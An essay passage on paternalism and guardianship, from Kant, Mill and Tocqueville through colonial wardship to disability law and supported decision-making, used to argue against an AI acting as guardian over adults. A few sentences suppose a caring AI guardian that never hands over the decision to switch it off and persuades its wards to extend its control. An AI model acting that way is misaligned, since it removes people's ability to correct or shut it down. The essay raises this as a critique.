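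Restrictions that parents defend as preparation seem harder to justify when the gap in ability between a person and whoever steers him won't close, because there is nothing to prepare him for. People often assume the opposite, that the less someone can do, the less it takes to justify steering him.

The man with the disability is a mixed case. His sister might insist that he practise a bus route with her, and she can stop insisting once he has learned it, as she could with a child. But she can't justify controlling his leases this way if he will never manage them alone. An AI that steered adults because it was better than they were would have this problem with everything it steered, because however much it taught them, its reason for steering would remain.

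### Theories that assume everyone catches up

In *Disabling Intervention*, McDonough and Taylor (2021) argue that philosophers of education have mostly written about children who will catch up with adults. Some, such as Harry Brighouse, justify steering children on the grounds of their welfare, since children know little about what makes a life go well. Others, such as Gina Schouten, want steering to turn children into people whom it would be insulting to steer. Both groups measure success by the reasoning and independence of a typical adult, a standard McDonough and Taylor call "able-mindedness".

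The theories apply poorly to a student who won't meet this standard. If her teachers expect her to have a guardian for life, they may see little point in preparing her for anything else. McDonough and Taylor describe schools that leave out citizenship education for students with intellectual disabilities and bring up guardianship when planning for these students' lives after school. A student like this may then seem to need a guardian at eighteen, partly because nobody taught her to manage without one.

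McDonough's son Owen, who is twenty-five and has an intellectual disability, writes careful messages to his friends entirely in capital letters. His parents tried for years to break the habit. Then his uncle suggested that capitals might help Owen tell words apart, and Owen does seem to read his own messages aloud more fluently than his friends' replies. McDonough and Taylor admit that this is speculation. If the uncle is right, the parents had been trying to correct Owen's solution to a problem they don't have.

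A superior mind could easily make the same mistake about ordinary adults. A person may find out what she wants by talking over a decision with friends who know nothing about the subject, but a machine might see those conversations as a waste of time.

McDonough and Taylor don't reject paternalism altogether. They are drawn to the philosopher Sigal Ben-Porath's proposal that adults should fit their steering to how children actually make decisions instead of measuring children against adult abilities, though they worry that prejudice would still affect what teachers notice. This would be fairer to Owen. But typical adulthood, whatever its faults as a standard, also marked the point at which parents should stop steering, and McDonough and Taylor offer no other. Without one, a guardian could respect every unusual form of human agency and still steer people indefinitely.

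### Grown people who stay minors

People can also remain dependent when nothing is wrong with their abilities. Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" defines minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He calls it self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. They rely on a book for their understanding, a spiritual adviser for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. Kant writes, "I need not think, if only I can pay." A single AI adviser could replace all three and do their jobs better.

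Kant also blames the guardians, who keep people in a kind of baby-walker and then warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Eventually a person "is really unable for the time being" to think for himself, because nobody has let him try. An honest test of his abilities would support the guardians' warning, even though they caused his inability.

Kant answers that the danger is small and that people would learn to walk after a few falls. This fits the evidence that learners need to make mistakes. His answer is less reassuring if someone could lose her house through one mistake, under a contract that no human could understand.

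In *Theory and Practice*, a later essay from 1793, Kant calls a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children "the greatest conceivable despotism", even when the ruler is kind. People disagree about what happiness consists of, so nobody may force others to be happy in his way. Under a fatherly ruler, subjects would have to wait for him to judge how they ought to be happy, and they would depend on his kindness for him to want them to be happy at all. The objection applies to a wiser ruler too, because it doesn't assume that the ruler judges badly.

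However, Kant applied his principle against treating adults as children only to people "capable of possessing rights", and he limited full citizenship to adult men who were their own masters. That excluded women, servants, shop assistants and barbers, and the principle doesn't help them because he had already classed them as dependants.

Kant also admired Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch. The political theorist Robert S. Taylor reads Kant as accepting absolute rule as a stage on the way to self-government, with the monarch himself starting the transition. Taylor argues that each step could be in the monarch's short-run interest, which might give a king's subjects some hope. But an AI that needed nothing from its subjects might have no such interest.

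In *Democracy in America*, the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville expected democracies to produce guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It works hard for their happiness but insists on being the only judge of it. The fathers he observed in America, by contrast, had absolute authority over small children because the children were weak, and that authority relaxed day by day as a son approached manhood.

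Tocqueville didn't think choosing one's guardians solved the problem. He expected voters to leave their dependence just long enough to pick a master, and to pick badly after years without practice in running their own affairs. He still thought an elected guardian was far better than one who answered to nobody. His forecast looks too gloomy so far, since democracies have built large welfare states and their citizens still regularly vote governments out. But an AI might choose a person's friends and plan her week, which a welfare office doesn't do.

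### Peoples treated as wards

Governments have run guardianships over millions of adults, mostly colonised peoples, and they often described what they were doing in the language of childhood.

In *On Liberty*, Mill excluded societies in their "nonage", or legal minority, from his principle of liberty. He considered despotism over "barbarians" legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded, but only until they could improve through free and equal discussion. Mill published this a year after leaving the East India Company, which had governed much of India and employed him for thirty-five years. His standard was a threshold that didn't require Indians to catch up with the British. But he named no independent judge of whether they had met it, which in practice left the decision to the rulers.

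Mill's later *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) allows leading-strings, the reins parents used to hold up a toddler, only for training a people to walk alone. Mill also imagines a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive nation. This despot may be the closest thing in older philosophy to a superior mind. Mill grants that he might govern well, but objects that hardly anyone will take the trouble to think about public affairs if their conclusions can have no effect, so the people's abilities will shrink. He even thinks that a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in an advanced country, because people lose the spirit to resist. The argument is strong, but it seems to count equally against his exception for India, where the ruled had just as little reason to think about public affairs.

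In the United States, wardship began without any finding that the wards were incapable. In 1831 the Cherokee Nation, which by then had a written constitution and a newspaper, asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing laws that would have destroyed the nation as a political society and taken its land. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were a state "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". Yet he held that they were in a "state of pupilage" and that their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". Since they were not a foreign state, they could not bring the case.

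Marshall's reasons for comparing the Cherokees to wards were that they lived inside American borders, had accepted American protection by treaty and relied on American power. These reasons describe who was stronger, which growing up would not have changed. Only the guardian, the United States, had the job of deciding when the wardship should end. Within a decade the federal government had forced most of the Cherokees to move west, and thousands died.

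American officials later did create a test. From 1887, Congress divided much tribal land into individual plots, which the government would hold in trust for twenty-five years. From 1906, the Secretary of the Interior could release an owner sooner if he judged them competent. In 1934, Congress extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Meanwhile, the government leased land for grazing, timber and oil, and was supposed to pay the income into the owners' accounts.

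Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the US government in 1996 because it could not say how much it owed the Native American landowners whose land it held in trust. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. Cobell had been her tribe's treasurer and had helped found a bank, so she was very probably better at keeping accounts than the government that acted as her guardian. The settlement compensated the owners and paid for buying up small shares of land, but it left the trust in place.

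After the First World War, the victors tried to make guardianship more respectable. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant covered former German and Ottoman territories whose peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves" in "the strenuous conditions of the modern world", conditions that the "advanced nations" had largely created. It entrusted the peoples' "tutelage" to those nations, which had to report to the League every year.

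The Covenant sorted the territories by their supposed stage of development. Some former Ottoman communities were to receive advice until they could stand alone, and their wishes were to count in choosing who gave it. Central African peoples got an outside administration with no stated end. South West Africa and some Pacific islands could be run as part of the guardian's own territory, partly because they were small, remote or thinly populated, reasons that have nothing to do with whether people can govern themselves. Article 22 has no rule about who decides that a people can stand alone. Britain, as Iraq's guardian, recommended its independence. The League agreed in 1932, and Britain kept its air bases there.

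South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. In 1946 it told the League that it would keep honouring its obligations after the League dissolved. According to Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023), it also insisted that same year that the mandate had lapsed and that it did not have to agree a replacement with the new United Nations. In effect, South Africa was a guardian claiming it could keep its ward because the body supervising the guardianship no longer existed.

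In 1966 the United Nations ended the mandate over Namibia and told South Africa to leave. The International Court of Justice found in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence was illegal. South Africa had offered evidence that its policy of separate development served the inhabitants' well-being, but the judges held that they didn't need it, because apartheid plainly violated the inhabitants' rights. The court also called a guardian's rights "mere tools" for carrying out its duties, which is close to Locke's view of parents, and held that a trust of this kind does not lapse "before the achievement of its purpose". The General Assembly could end the mandate but had no power to make South Africa leave, and Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

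Most of the other mandates became UN trusteeships, with closer international supervision. The General Assembly usually approved the end of each one, sometimes after the inhabitants had voted under UN supervision, as Western Samoans did in 1961. By 1971 only two of fifteen former mandates, excluding Namibia, were still under UN tutelage, and the last trusteeship, in Palau, ended in 1994. In 1960 the Assembly had declared that a lack of preparation must never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. So these wards mostly went free after other countries stopped accepting that they should have to pass a test of maturity first.

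The analogy to AI fails in an important way, because these peoples were as capable as their guardians, while a superior mind would be right to claim greater ability. They often lacked weapons, money or experience of foreign institutions, and their guardians called this immaturity because it suited them. The record is therefore good evidence of how guardians act when they profit from finding their wards unready, but it is much weaker evidence about a guardian with nothing to gain.

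The Namibian case is still useful for thinking about who should judge whether people are ready to govern themselves. Namibians had neighbours, foreign governments and independent judges who could see through South Africa's claims, since all of them were about as clever as the South African government. People who disputed a superior mind's verdict on their maturity might find nobody able to check it except another AI. The 1960 principle that people need not prove themselves ready before they govern themselves never depended on colonial officials being wrong about everyone's abilities, though people would give up more by following it if the guardian were right.

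### How the dependence might end

An advocate of a parental AI could reply that people can be mature enough to run their own affairs without being as capable as the AI. Daughters leave home while their mothers still know more, and nobody thought that Samoans had to match New Zealand's civil service before becoming independent. This is right, and it answers the worry that humans could never be released from the guardianship of an AI that keeps improving.

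But the advocate must then say what level counts as mature. If it is the level at which ordinary adults now run their lives, most adults have already reached it, and the AI had no reason to take charge. If it is higher, when adults become free depends on whether the level stays fixed. Suppose maturity requires a score of 130, and an adult who scores 100 gains 3 points a year. She will be free in ten years. If the requirement rises by 2 points a year because life keeps getting more complicated, she will need thirty years. If it rises by 3, she will never be free, although she is learning as fast as before.

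A guardian could also give up control one kind of decision at a time, as parents do when they let children choose their clothes before their schools. Tocqueville would have wanted a guardian to begin with everyday matters, because he thought freedom was, if anything, more necessary in small things than in great ones. People meet petty control daily, and it wears down their will. The Native American landowners had more freedom in great matters than in small ones. All of them were US citizens by 1924, and many could vote for president, but they couldn't collect their own rent.

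Somebody also has to choose which decisions to hand over to people next. If the guardian chooses, it could in good faith hand over decisions about meals, holidays and careers, yet never get to the decision about whether people may switch it off.

Enhancement might let the ward grow up, much as a child does. If drugs, implants or genetic changes made people much more capable, they could pass a fixed threshold even if they never caught up with the AI. But a guardian that designed the enhancement would be designing the people who later judged whether it had treated them well. It might also remove habits whose purpose it hadn't understood, as Owen's parents did. An implant that only the AI could maintain would make people more capable but no less dependent. These problems are smaller if people can choose whether to be enhanced, but the choice is hardly free if anyone who refuses has to remain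 a ward.

The last reply is that a guardian could bind itself to give up control on a set date, so that nobody would have to judge whether the ward is ready. Kant thought an agreement to keep a people under an unchangeable church creed was void, though they might accept a fixed creed "for a determinate short time" while they stayed free to criticise it in public. Mill similarly excused a temporary dictatorship only if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

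Setting an end date for guardianship has worked at least once. In 1950 the United Nations put the former Italian colony of Somaliland under Italian trusteeship, with independence due in ten years. Somalia became independent in July 1960, a few months early. But the General Assembly had set the date, and Italy, a defeated power, had a reason to meet it because it wanted to be admitted to the United Nations.

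The American land trusts were also due to end on a set date, twenty-five years after each owner received a plot, but Congress removed the date. There was a decent argument for this, since many owners whose trusts had ended had lost their land to unpaid taxes or dishonest buyers, and tribes had lost about two-thirds of their land since 1887. Releasing wards on schedule can do real harm, and a caring guardian then has a good reason to extend the date. A superior mind could probably find such a reason every time, and might well persuade its wards to ask for the extension.

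## Guardianship and supported decision-making in disability law

The American land trusts made one government the guardian of many people at once. Courts more often appoint a guardian for a single adult, usually someone with dementia, an intellectual disability, a brain injury or a severe mental illness. Many of these people will never be as capable as those who help them, so disability law has had to work out how to treat adults who will depend on others indefinitely. Over the past twenty years, many reformers have come to think that these adults need help making their own decisions rather than someone to decide for them.

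### How an adult gets a guardian

The guardianship process varies by country and, in the United States, by state, but it usually begins when a relative, a hospital or a social worker petitions a court. The court notifies the person who would be placed under guardianship and often gives her a lawyer or sends an investigator to meet her. A doctor or psychologist reports on what she can and cannot do. At a hearing, a judge decides whether she lacks the capacity to manage her affairs and, in many places, whether a milder measure, such as a bank account that needs two signatures, would be enough.

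If the judge appoints a guardian, the person becomes a ward. A full guardian can decide where she lives, which treatment she has and how she spends her money. A limited guardian has only the powers that the court lists, which might cover only the sale of a house. Within those powers, the guardian makes the legally valid decisions instead of the ward, which is called substitute decision-making. The guardianship normally lasts until she dies or a court ends it, and asking a court to end it is hard when someone else controls the money for a lawyer.

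*General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, describes three ways legal systems have found people incapable. Some systems rely on a diagnosis, so that anyone with schizophrenia, for example, loses the right to decide. Others infer incapacity from a decision's bad consequences. The functional approach asks whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information, which is close to the test of competence that Bromwich and Millum propose. Judging people by consequences would be especially dangerous if a superior mind were the judge, because it could find fault with almost anyone's plans.

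### Three standards for one decision

A guardian also needs a standard for deciding. Suppose Daniel is twenty-six, has an intellectual disability and lives with his parents. He wants to move into a flat with his friend Martin, who is good company but careless with money. Martin has borrowed from Daniel twice and repaid him once. Daniel can't understand a lease, and his sister, who is his guardian, decides whether he can move.

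Under the best interests standard, she chooses what is objectively best for Daniel. She would weigh Martin's debts and the risk that Daniel forgets his epilepsy tablets against the companionship and the pleasure of having a home of his own. His wishes count, nowadays usually for a good deal, but she does the weighing. If she thinks he will be poor and miserable within a year, she should keep him at home.

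Under another standard, substituted judgement, she would choose what Daniel would have chosen if he were competent. According to *Adverse consequences of article 12* (Scholten and Gather, 2017), most legal systems prefer this standard to best interests for medical treatment, and put any wishes the patient expressed while competent ahead of both. Substituted judgement works fairly well for the retired builder with dementia, who voiced opinions on most things for fifty years. But Daniel has had his disability since birth. Without it he might have gone to university, made other friends and never gone to the bowling club, so imagining that person gives his sister little guidance on what to do for Daniel.

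Under the will and preferences standard, Daniel's sister should follow what he wants and values. The standard goes with supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to understand, make and communicate decisions that remain his own. His sister would stop being his guardian. She might read him the lease in plain words, raise the unpaid loan while Martin is in the room, set up an automatic payment for the rent and suggest a trial weekend. She can also tell Daniel that she thinks he is making a mistake, but if he still wants to go, he can sign the lease and go.

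The standards often lead to the same decision, since a careful guardian may conclude that Daniel wants the flat so much that moving is best for him. They lead to different decisions when she is confident that he is wrong. The adviser that rearranged the schoolteacher's page was in effect following a best-interests standard, with better forecasts than any sister could make.

### Sharon Kowalski's guardians

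Sharon Kowalski taught physical education in Minnesota and lived with her partner, Karen Thompson, in St. Cloud. They had exchanged rings and named each other as insurance beneficiaries, but Kowalski's parents didn't know that they were a couple. In November 1983, a crash involving a drunk driver left Kowalski with severe brain injuries. Her father, Donald, became her guardian the next year. Thompson agreed because she expected to be able to visit. In July 1985, the court gave him complete control over visits. He stopped Thompson from visiting and moved his daughter to a nursing home five hours' drive away.

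Thompson appealed and lost. Relatives and nursing home staff had testified that Kowalski seemed depressed after the visits, and the appeal court thought that ending them might be in her best interests. The family's doctor had written that visits would expose her to "a high risk of sexual abuse". No judge asked specialists to assess whether Kowalski could express a wish about visitors, and what it was if she could, until 1988. They found that she could, and Thompson began visiting again early in 1989, after a gap of more than three years.

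By then, Donald Kowalski's health was failing and he wanted to give up the guardianship. Thompson applied for it and called sixteen medical witnesses. In April 1991 the trial judge accepted that Kowalski consistently answered "St. Cloud with Karen" when asked where she would like to live, but he appointed a family friend. That December, in *In re Guardianship of Kowalski*, the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed his decision and made Thompson the guardian. The statute required courts to act in a ward's best interests and to consider her reasonable preference. All the medical testimony was that Kowalski could reliably express one.

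The courts applied the best-interests test both when Thompson lost and when she won. The wording of the standard seems to have mattered less than whether anybody had asked Kowalski what she wanted. The case is good evidence that a person may still know whom she trusts after losing much of her ability to manage her affairs. But Kowalski remained a ward, and Thompson could lawfully have overruled her on other matters. Under supported decision-making, Kowalski's choice of Thompson would have had legal force by itself, though somebody would still have had to check that the choice was hers.

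### Article 12 and what it leaves out

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" in every part of life, and to give them access to any support they need to use it. States must also provide safeguards against abuse, so that measures affecting legal capacity respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", involve no conflict of interest, last for the shortest time possible and face regular independent review.

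Article 12 of the CRPD doesn't say whether guardianship may continue. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in a legal commentary on the convention, explains how this came about. Canada proposed that an independent authority could appoint a representative for someone who was unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. Many states liked the idea, but a coalition of disability organisations refused any wording that would legitimise guardianship. Canada then suggested leaving the question out of the text. The final paragraph on safeguards combined ideas from both sides so that, according to one participant, everyone could see what they wanted in it. When they ratified the convention, eight states, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making or guardianship.

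During the talks, the chair asked the coalition whether some extreme cases required a guardian. Its representative replied that support can range from zero to 100%. When the chair asked whether 100% support was in fact substitution, the representative said that a need for 100% would become 99%, then 98%, and so on. This might describe a man recovering from a head injury, but the builder with dementia will need more support over time, and someone in a permanent coma will always need 100%. The coalition gave a better answer when it said that supported decision-making puts the person "at the center of the discourse", since this doesn't depend on the person getting better.

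### The UN committee's reading

The UN committee is the body of experts that monitors the convention, and its General Comment sides with the coalition. It separates mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and to act on them in ways the law recognises. Guardianship laws make a person's standing depend on her skill. The UN committee holds that everyone has legal capacity, and that no lack of mental capacity, whether real or supposed, justifies taking it away. (States may still restrict it for reasons such as bankruptcy, if they treat everybody alike.)

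The committee rejects functional tests because, in practice, only disabled people have to take them, and because assessors cannot reliably assess how another person's mind works. A superior mind that tested everyone accurately might meet both objections. The General Comment's main claim, that the standing to decide doesn't depend on skill, is therefore more useful for an ordinary adult.

Support can mean a trusted friend who helps with certain decisions, advice from people with similar experience, a sign language interpreter or a bank that explains its accounts in plain words. It must follow the person's will and preferences, however much of it he needs. He can refuse it, change his supporter or end the arrangement at any time, and other people must be able to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring his wishes. States may refuse some other adjustments for disabled people as a disproportionate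 burden, but not support. This is stricter than asking a guardian to try every affordable form of help before taking over.

If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" replaces best interests as the standard. Suppose Daniel has a stroke before he can move into the flat and cannot communicate at all. Someone applying best interests might pick the care home with the best physiotherapy. A supporter looking for the best interpretation would talk to Martin, take into account that Daniel had talked about the flat for two years and had hated his one stay in a residential home, and try hard to make the flat work.

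Both are guessing, but only the supporter is guessing about Daniel in particular. Still, it is hard to deny that the supporter is now making the decision. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments in favor of respect for will and preferences*, accepts that interpreting a person's will and preferences is full of uncertainty, but insists that it differs radically from assessing whether the person is fit to decide.

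### England, Ireland, Peru and Colombia

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, which also covers Wales, still makes legal authority depend on a functional test. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* summarises the Act's five principles. Carers and professionals should assume that people have capacity, support them to decide for themselves, accept that someone who makes unwise decisions may still have capacity, act in the best interests of anyone who lacks it, and consider less restrictive options first. Nobody may vote or marry on another person's behalf. *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021) says more exactly that an unwise decision isn't enough by itself to show incapacity. Daniel therefore has the right to choose to live with a careless friend only if he can understand and weigh what that involves.

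Whoever decides for him must then consider his past and present wishes, his beliefs and values, and whatever else he would have taken into account. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* (Finnerty and Laing, 2022) traces how the best-interests standard has changed since the late 1980s, when it meant treatment in line with accepted medical practice. English judges have gradually given more weight to what people want. Scotland avoided the phrase "best interests" and required that any intervention benefit the person. Some of its courts have still drifted back towards a best-interests approach, so a statute's wording is evidently a poor guide to how judges will treat people.

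Scotland avoided the phrase "best interests" because the concept came from child law. In the 1990s the Scottish Law Commission did not want to extend it to adults with dementia or head injuries. These adults had once had full mental powers, and the Commission thought it wrong to equate them with children.

The English courts are still deciding how far the Act reaches. In May 2026, 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* noted that a hospital trust had asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal in a case about clinical decisions for adults without capacity.

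Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 replaced the nineteenth-century wardship system with three levels of support. At the lowest, Daniel could appoint an assistant to explain the lease but would decide alone. If he needed more help, he could decide jointly with a co-decision-maker, who must normally go along with what he wants unless serious harm is foreseeable. If that wasn't enough, a court could appoint a representative to decide for him. The representative must give effect to Daniel's will and preferences as far as practicable, but must also act for his benefit. Finnerty and Laing point out that the Act doesn't make clear what happens when these duties conflict.

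The Act came into force on 26 April 2023 and, according to the Government of Ireland's *Legislative amendments to Part 6* (2026), gave the courts three years to review the capacity of every adult ward. The courts did not finish in time, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Capacity for change* (2026) reports that about 1,400 people were still wards on 17 March 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. Parliament then passed the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026*, which lets the court extend the time for individual wards. Congress also had decent reasons for extending the American land trusts, but it set no new end date, whereas the Irish extensions may not exceed eighteen months in total.

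Peru's reform of September 2018 and Colombia's of 2019 both went further than Ireland's. In *Supported Decision Making in South America*, Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober (2021) describe Colombia as having eliminated guardianship in favour of supported decision-making. Colombian law presumes that every adult has legal capacity, and a judge can appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any wish. Peru also recognises disabled adults' full legal capacity, but kept guardianship for people in a coma who have not already named a supporter.

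The four laws would treat Daniel roughly like this:

| Country | If he understands the lease with help | If he still can't understand it | If nobody can tell what he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | He decides, however unwisely | Someone else decides in his best interests | Someone else decides in his best interests |
| Ireland | He decides, alone or with a co-decision-maker | A court can appoint a representative | A court can appoint a representative |
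| Peru | He decides | He decides, with support | A judge can appoint a supporter, or a guardian if he is in a coma |
| Colombia | He decides | He decides, with support | A judge can appoint a supporter, who uses the best interpretation |

In practice, the laws work less neatly than the table suggests. Spain reformed its law in 2021, but *Supported Decision-Making Inventory*, a paper on measuring this kind of support there, says that paternalistic assumptions persist in legal, organisational and everyday settings.

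### Whether guardianship should end altogether

The committee says that states must abolish substitute decision-making and that offering support alongside it is not enough. Many psychiatrists and lawyers think abolition would hurt the people it is meant to protect.

Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argue that the General Comment threatens disabled people's rights to health, liberty and life. They also point out that if the law must treat everyone's legal capacity as intact at all times, courts can no longer justify diverting mentally ill defendants from the criminal justice system. For example, a man who attacked a stranger during a delusion would be treated as legally capable and might go to prison.

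In its *WPA Statement on General Comment to the CRPD*, the World Psychiatric Association supports keeping substitute decision-making for medical cases such as these. People with dementia may lose their savings to someone who exploits their confusion, patients with delirium may refuse life-saving treatment, and severely depressed people may try to kill themselves because hopelessness is part of the illness. The association wants safeguards, including narrow criteria, hearings, lawyers, time limits and regular review.

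Scholten and Gather argue that asking for a patient's consent protects her well-being, because she is usually the best judge of it, and lets her live by her own idea of a good life. During a severe psychotic episode, they argue, following her refusal may do neither. For example, a nurse who has had two episodes might take her medication faithfully when she is well, because she dreads losing her job. In a third episode, she might refuse it because she believes that her colleagues have poisoned it. Doctors who respected this refusal would be acting on a belief that she would reject a month later.

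The committee's best reply is that she can plan ahead, as Odysseus did with his sailors. While she is well, she can write down what she wants done and what should trigger it. This seems right for someone in her third episode, but it doesn't help someone in her first. The General Comment also tells states to end forced treatment and to respect people's decisions even in a crisis, so it is unclear what doctors may do if she has no plan and resists.

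The arguments are more evenly balanced for dementia. De Sabbata's *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2020) defends the committee's approach by arguing that a progressive illness has no natural point at which a person becomes incapable. Support can increase as the illness progresses, from simpler explanations to reconstructing what the person would want. This fits gradual decline better than a test that a person passes one month and fails the next. But suppose the retired builder gives his savings to a man he met last week. If the man deceived him, a court could treat that as undue influence and undo the gift. But if nobody deceived him and he is too confused to understand what he is giving away, the General Comment offers him little except advice.

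When a patient is in a coma, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither believes the patient is deciding anything, and the committee's "best interpretation" is close to what critics would call good substituted judgement. The committee's wording directs attention to the patient's own wishes, but it may hide that someone else has taken over. Adrian Ward, a Scottish lawyer whom Finnerty and Laing quote, warns that some support may really be "unregulated substitute decision-making". Guardians usually have to answer to a court, so calling a guardian a supporter could leave the ward with less protection.

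The critics also have a legal argument. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group that advised the British government, pointed out that the convention does not explicitly require states to abolish substitution. Since it protects a person's "rights, will and preferences", a state might have to protect his right to life against his preferences. But the project also thought that England's way of assessing best interests did not comply with the convention. In a case a little like Daniel's, a young man with an intellectual disability wanted to move to a remote part of northern Finland, where his former foster parents lived, and his court-appointed mentor refused. The European Court of Human Rights decided that the Finnish authorities had struck a proper balance between his self-determination and his protection.

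Some writers have tried to find a position in between. Scholten and Gather would give people support first, then assess their competence, and allow others to decide only for those who still fall short. The Canadians Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner propose a much lower threshold, under which a person keeps legal capacity as long as at least one other person who knows him can reasonably see a will or an intention in what he does. Daniel passes easily, and so does a woman who cannot speak but whose brother knows what her sounds mean, but someone in a coma does not. Scholten and Gather object that the nurse would pass too, since anyone who knows her can see that she intends to refuse the tablets.

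The critics seem right about delirium and first episodes of psychosis, where a short intervention may restore people's judgement. Their examples are a much weaker argument for appointing a full guardian for someone like Daniel, who has wanted the same thing for two years and will probably still want it next year.

### Dignity of risk

People who accept that Daniel may choose often still try to make sure he chooses something safe. Dignity of risk is the idea that taking reasonable risks is part of living as an adult, so carers who remove every danger also take away something valuable. It grew out of a club that Bengt Nirje started in Sweden in the late 1960s for people with and without intellectual disabilities. Members planned an outing, went on it and met afterwards to discuss it. The organisers told the members without disabilities to let the others make their own decisions, even mistaken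 ones.

Robert Perske, an American writer who gave the idea its name in 1972, wrote that "there can be crippling indignity in safety". He argued in part that people learn by failing. Daniel might lend Martin money a third time and learn nothing from it, but forbidding the loan would still take away a freedom that other adults have. Plenty of them lend money to unreliable friends without being taken to court for it.

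Carers have reason to be too careful, because a care worker who lets a resident walk to the shop is blamed if he falls but gets no credit for the 300 walks on which he doesn't. The General Comment tries to correct for this by requiring that protection against undue influence respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". For Daniel, this could mean comparing the flat with how other men his age live, because almost any flat will look dangerous next to his parents' house.

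Perske was talking about prudent risks, though, and didn't want people to walk into certain disaster. He thought that something is a risk only when nobody knows beforehand whether the person will succeed. If a superior mind were the carer and could predict with near certainty that the flat would end badly, it might say that Daniel was taking no risk in Perske's sense, and stop him. To protect Daniel from such a guardian, dignity of risk would have to include a right to make mistakes that somebody else can foresee.

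### What supported people have gained

Individual cases of supported decision-making can be encouraging, but one success doesn't show how most people would fare. Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Virginia, says that under guardianship she had to live in a group home, without her phone or laptop and cut off from her friends. In 2013 she won a court case that let her live with friends and make her own decisions with support.

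Vásquez Encalada and colleagues examined three pilot projects in South America, with 59 participants in total. About half had intellectual disabilities, and the rest had what the projects called psychosocial disabilities, roughly long-term mental health problems.

The Colombian pilot ran in Bogotá from 2015 to 2016 with 23 participants. Staff helped participants identify the people they could rely on and write down their goals, and trained relatives to give support. Interviews and observation suggested that some participants became more willing to speak up and that families changed how they helped. The evaluation didn't cover decisions with legal consequences, such as signing a contract.

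Twenty people in Lima took part in the Peruvian pilot between 2016 and 2018. Those with intellectual disabilities were mostly satisfied and reported more autonomy, but they had trouble reaching their goals, largely because they lacked effective support. Participants with psychosocial disabilities came less regularly and said it was therapeutic to meet others in the same position. Few in either group made decisions with legal consequences. The sixteen participants in the Argentine pilot discussed more serious matters, including treatment, sex, property and living independently. The main recommendation of the project's evaluation was to use flexible methods that disabled people help to design.

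Vásquez Encalada and colleagues conclude that the evaluations are too small to show which parts of the programmes work. None of the pilots included anyone with higher support needs, the group over whom the committee and its critics disagree most. Vásquez Encalada also works for the organisation that helped to run the Peruvian pilot. This is a reason for some caution about the positive findings, but it makes the frank account of the pilot's failures more believable.

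A broader review, *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, found 33 papers on how people with intellectual disabilities get support for everyday decisions, and 25 of the papers included disabled adults. These adults appreciated help from carers, but some felt that carers underestimated them, pressed them towards certain choices or decided for them. Members of one advocacy group said that belonging to it made them more confident about stating their preferences at planning meetings. These findings describe how people experienced support, which matters a great deal here, but they don't show whether people made better decisions or came to less harm.

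Pilots of this size could hardly have settled the question about safety. Suppose one ward in ten loses money to a swindler each year, and supported decision-making doubles the risk to one in five. In a pilot of twenty people, we would expect four victims a year, but there would be about a 21% chance of seeing two or fewer, and two is the number expected under guardianship. A study would need hundreds of people to detect even such a large difference reliably. It would also need a fair comparison group, because courts don't assign guardians at random. Wards with abusive guardians may also be the least able to report the abuse.

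Nobody has good evidence on whether supported decision-making is safer or more dangerous than guardianship. People who think adults have a right to decide for themselves may prefer it without such evidence, but they would need the evidence to tell Daniel's parents that he will be all right.

### Support without an end date

The General Comment says that support should build people's confidence and skills so that they can manage with less of it later, "if they so wish", and that states must train them to judge when they need less. Learning is therefore optional, and a person who declines it keeps his standing. Support can continue for life because it leaves decisions with the person, whereas developmental paternalism takes them away and so has to be temporary.

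The committee also keeps the line between children and adults that Schrag found hard to justify by ability. For disabled children, the convention makes best interests a primary consideration and gives their views weight according to their age and maturity. The committee rejects that standard for adults, however much help they need, so it would not apply to a forty-year-old man who reads like a six-year-old.

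This is a problem for the claim that a superior mind is to adults what a parent is to a child. The claim assumes that people who will always need help from someone much abler must be something like children, but disability law has found a way to treat them as adults who make their own decisions with support. Critics have shown that this doesn't suit everyone, but their best examples are people who are delirious, psychotic or unconscious, and the schoolteacher is none of these. Daniel will probably need somebody to read him every lease he ever signs, and under Colombia's law he still signs it himself. If he has that right, it is hard to see why a schoolteacher should lose the right to choose her own career because an AI understands aviation better than she does.

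## AI as a supporter rather than a guardian

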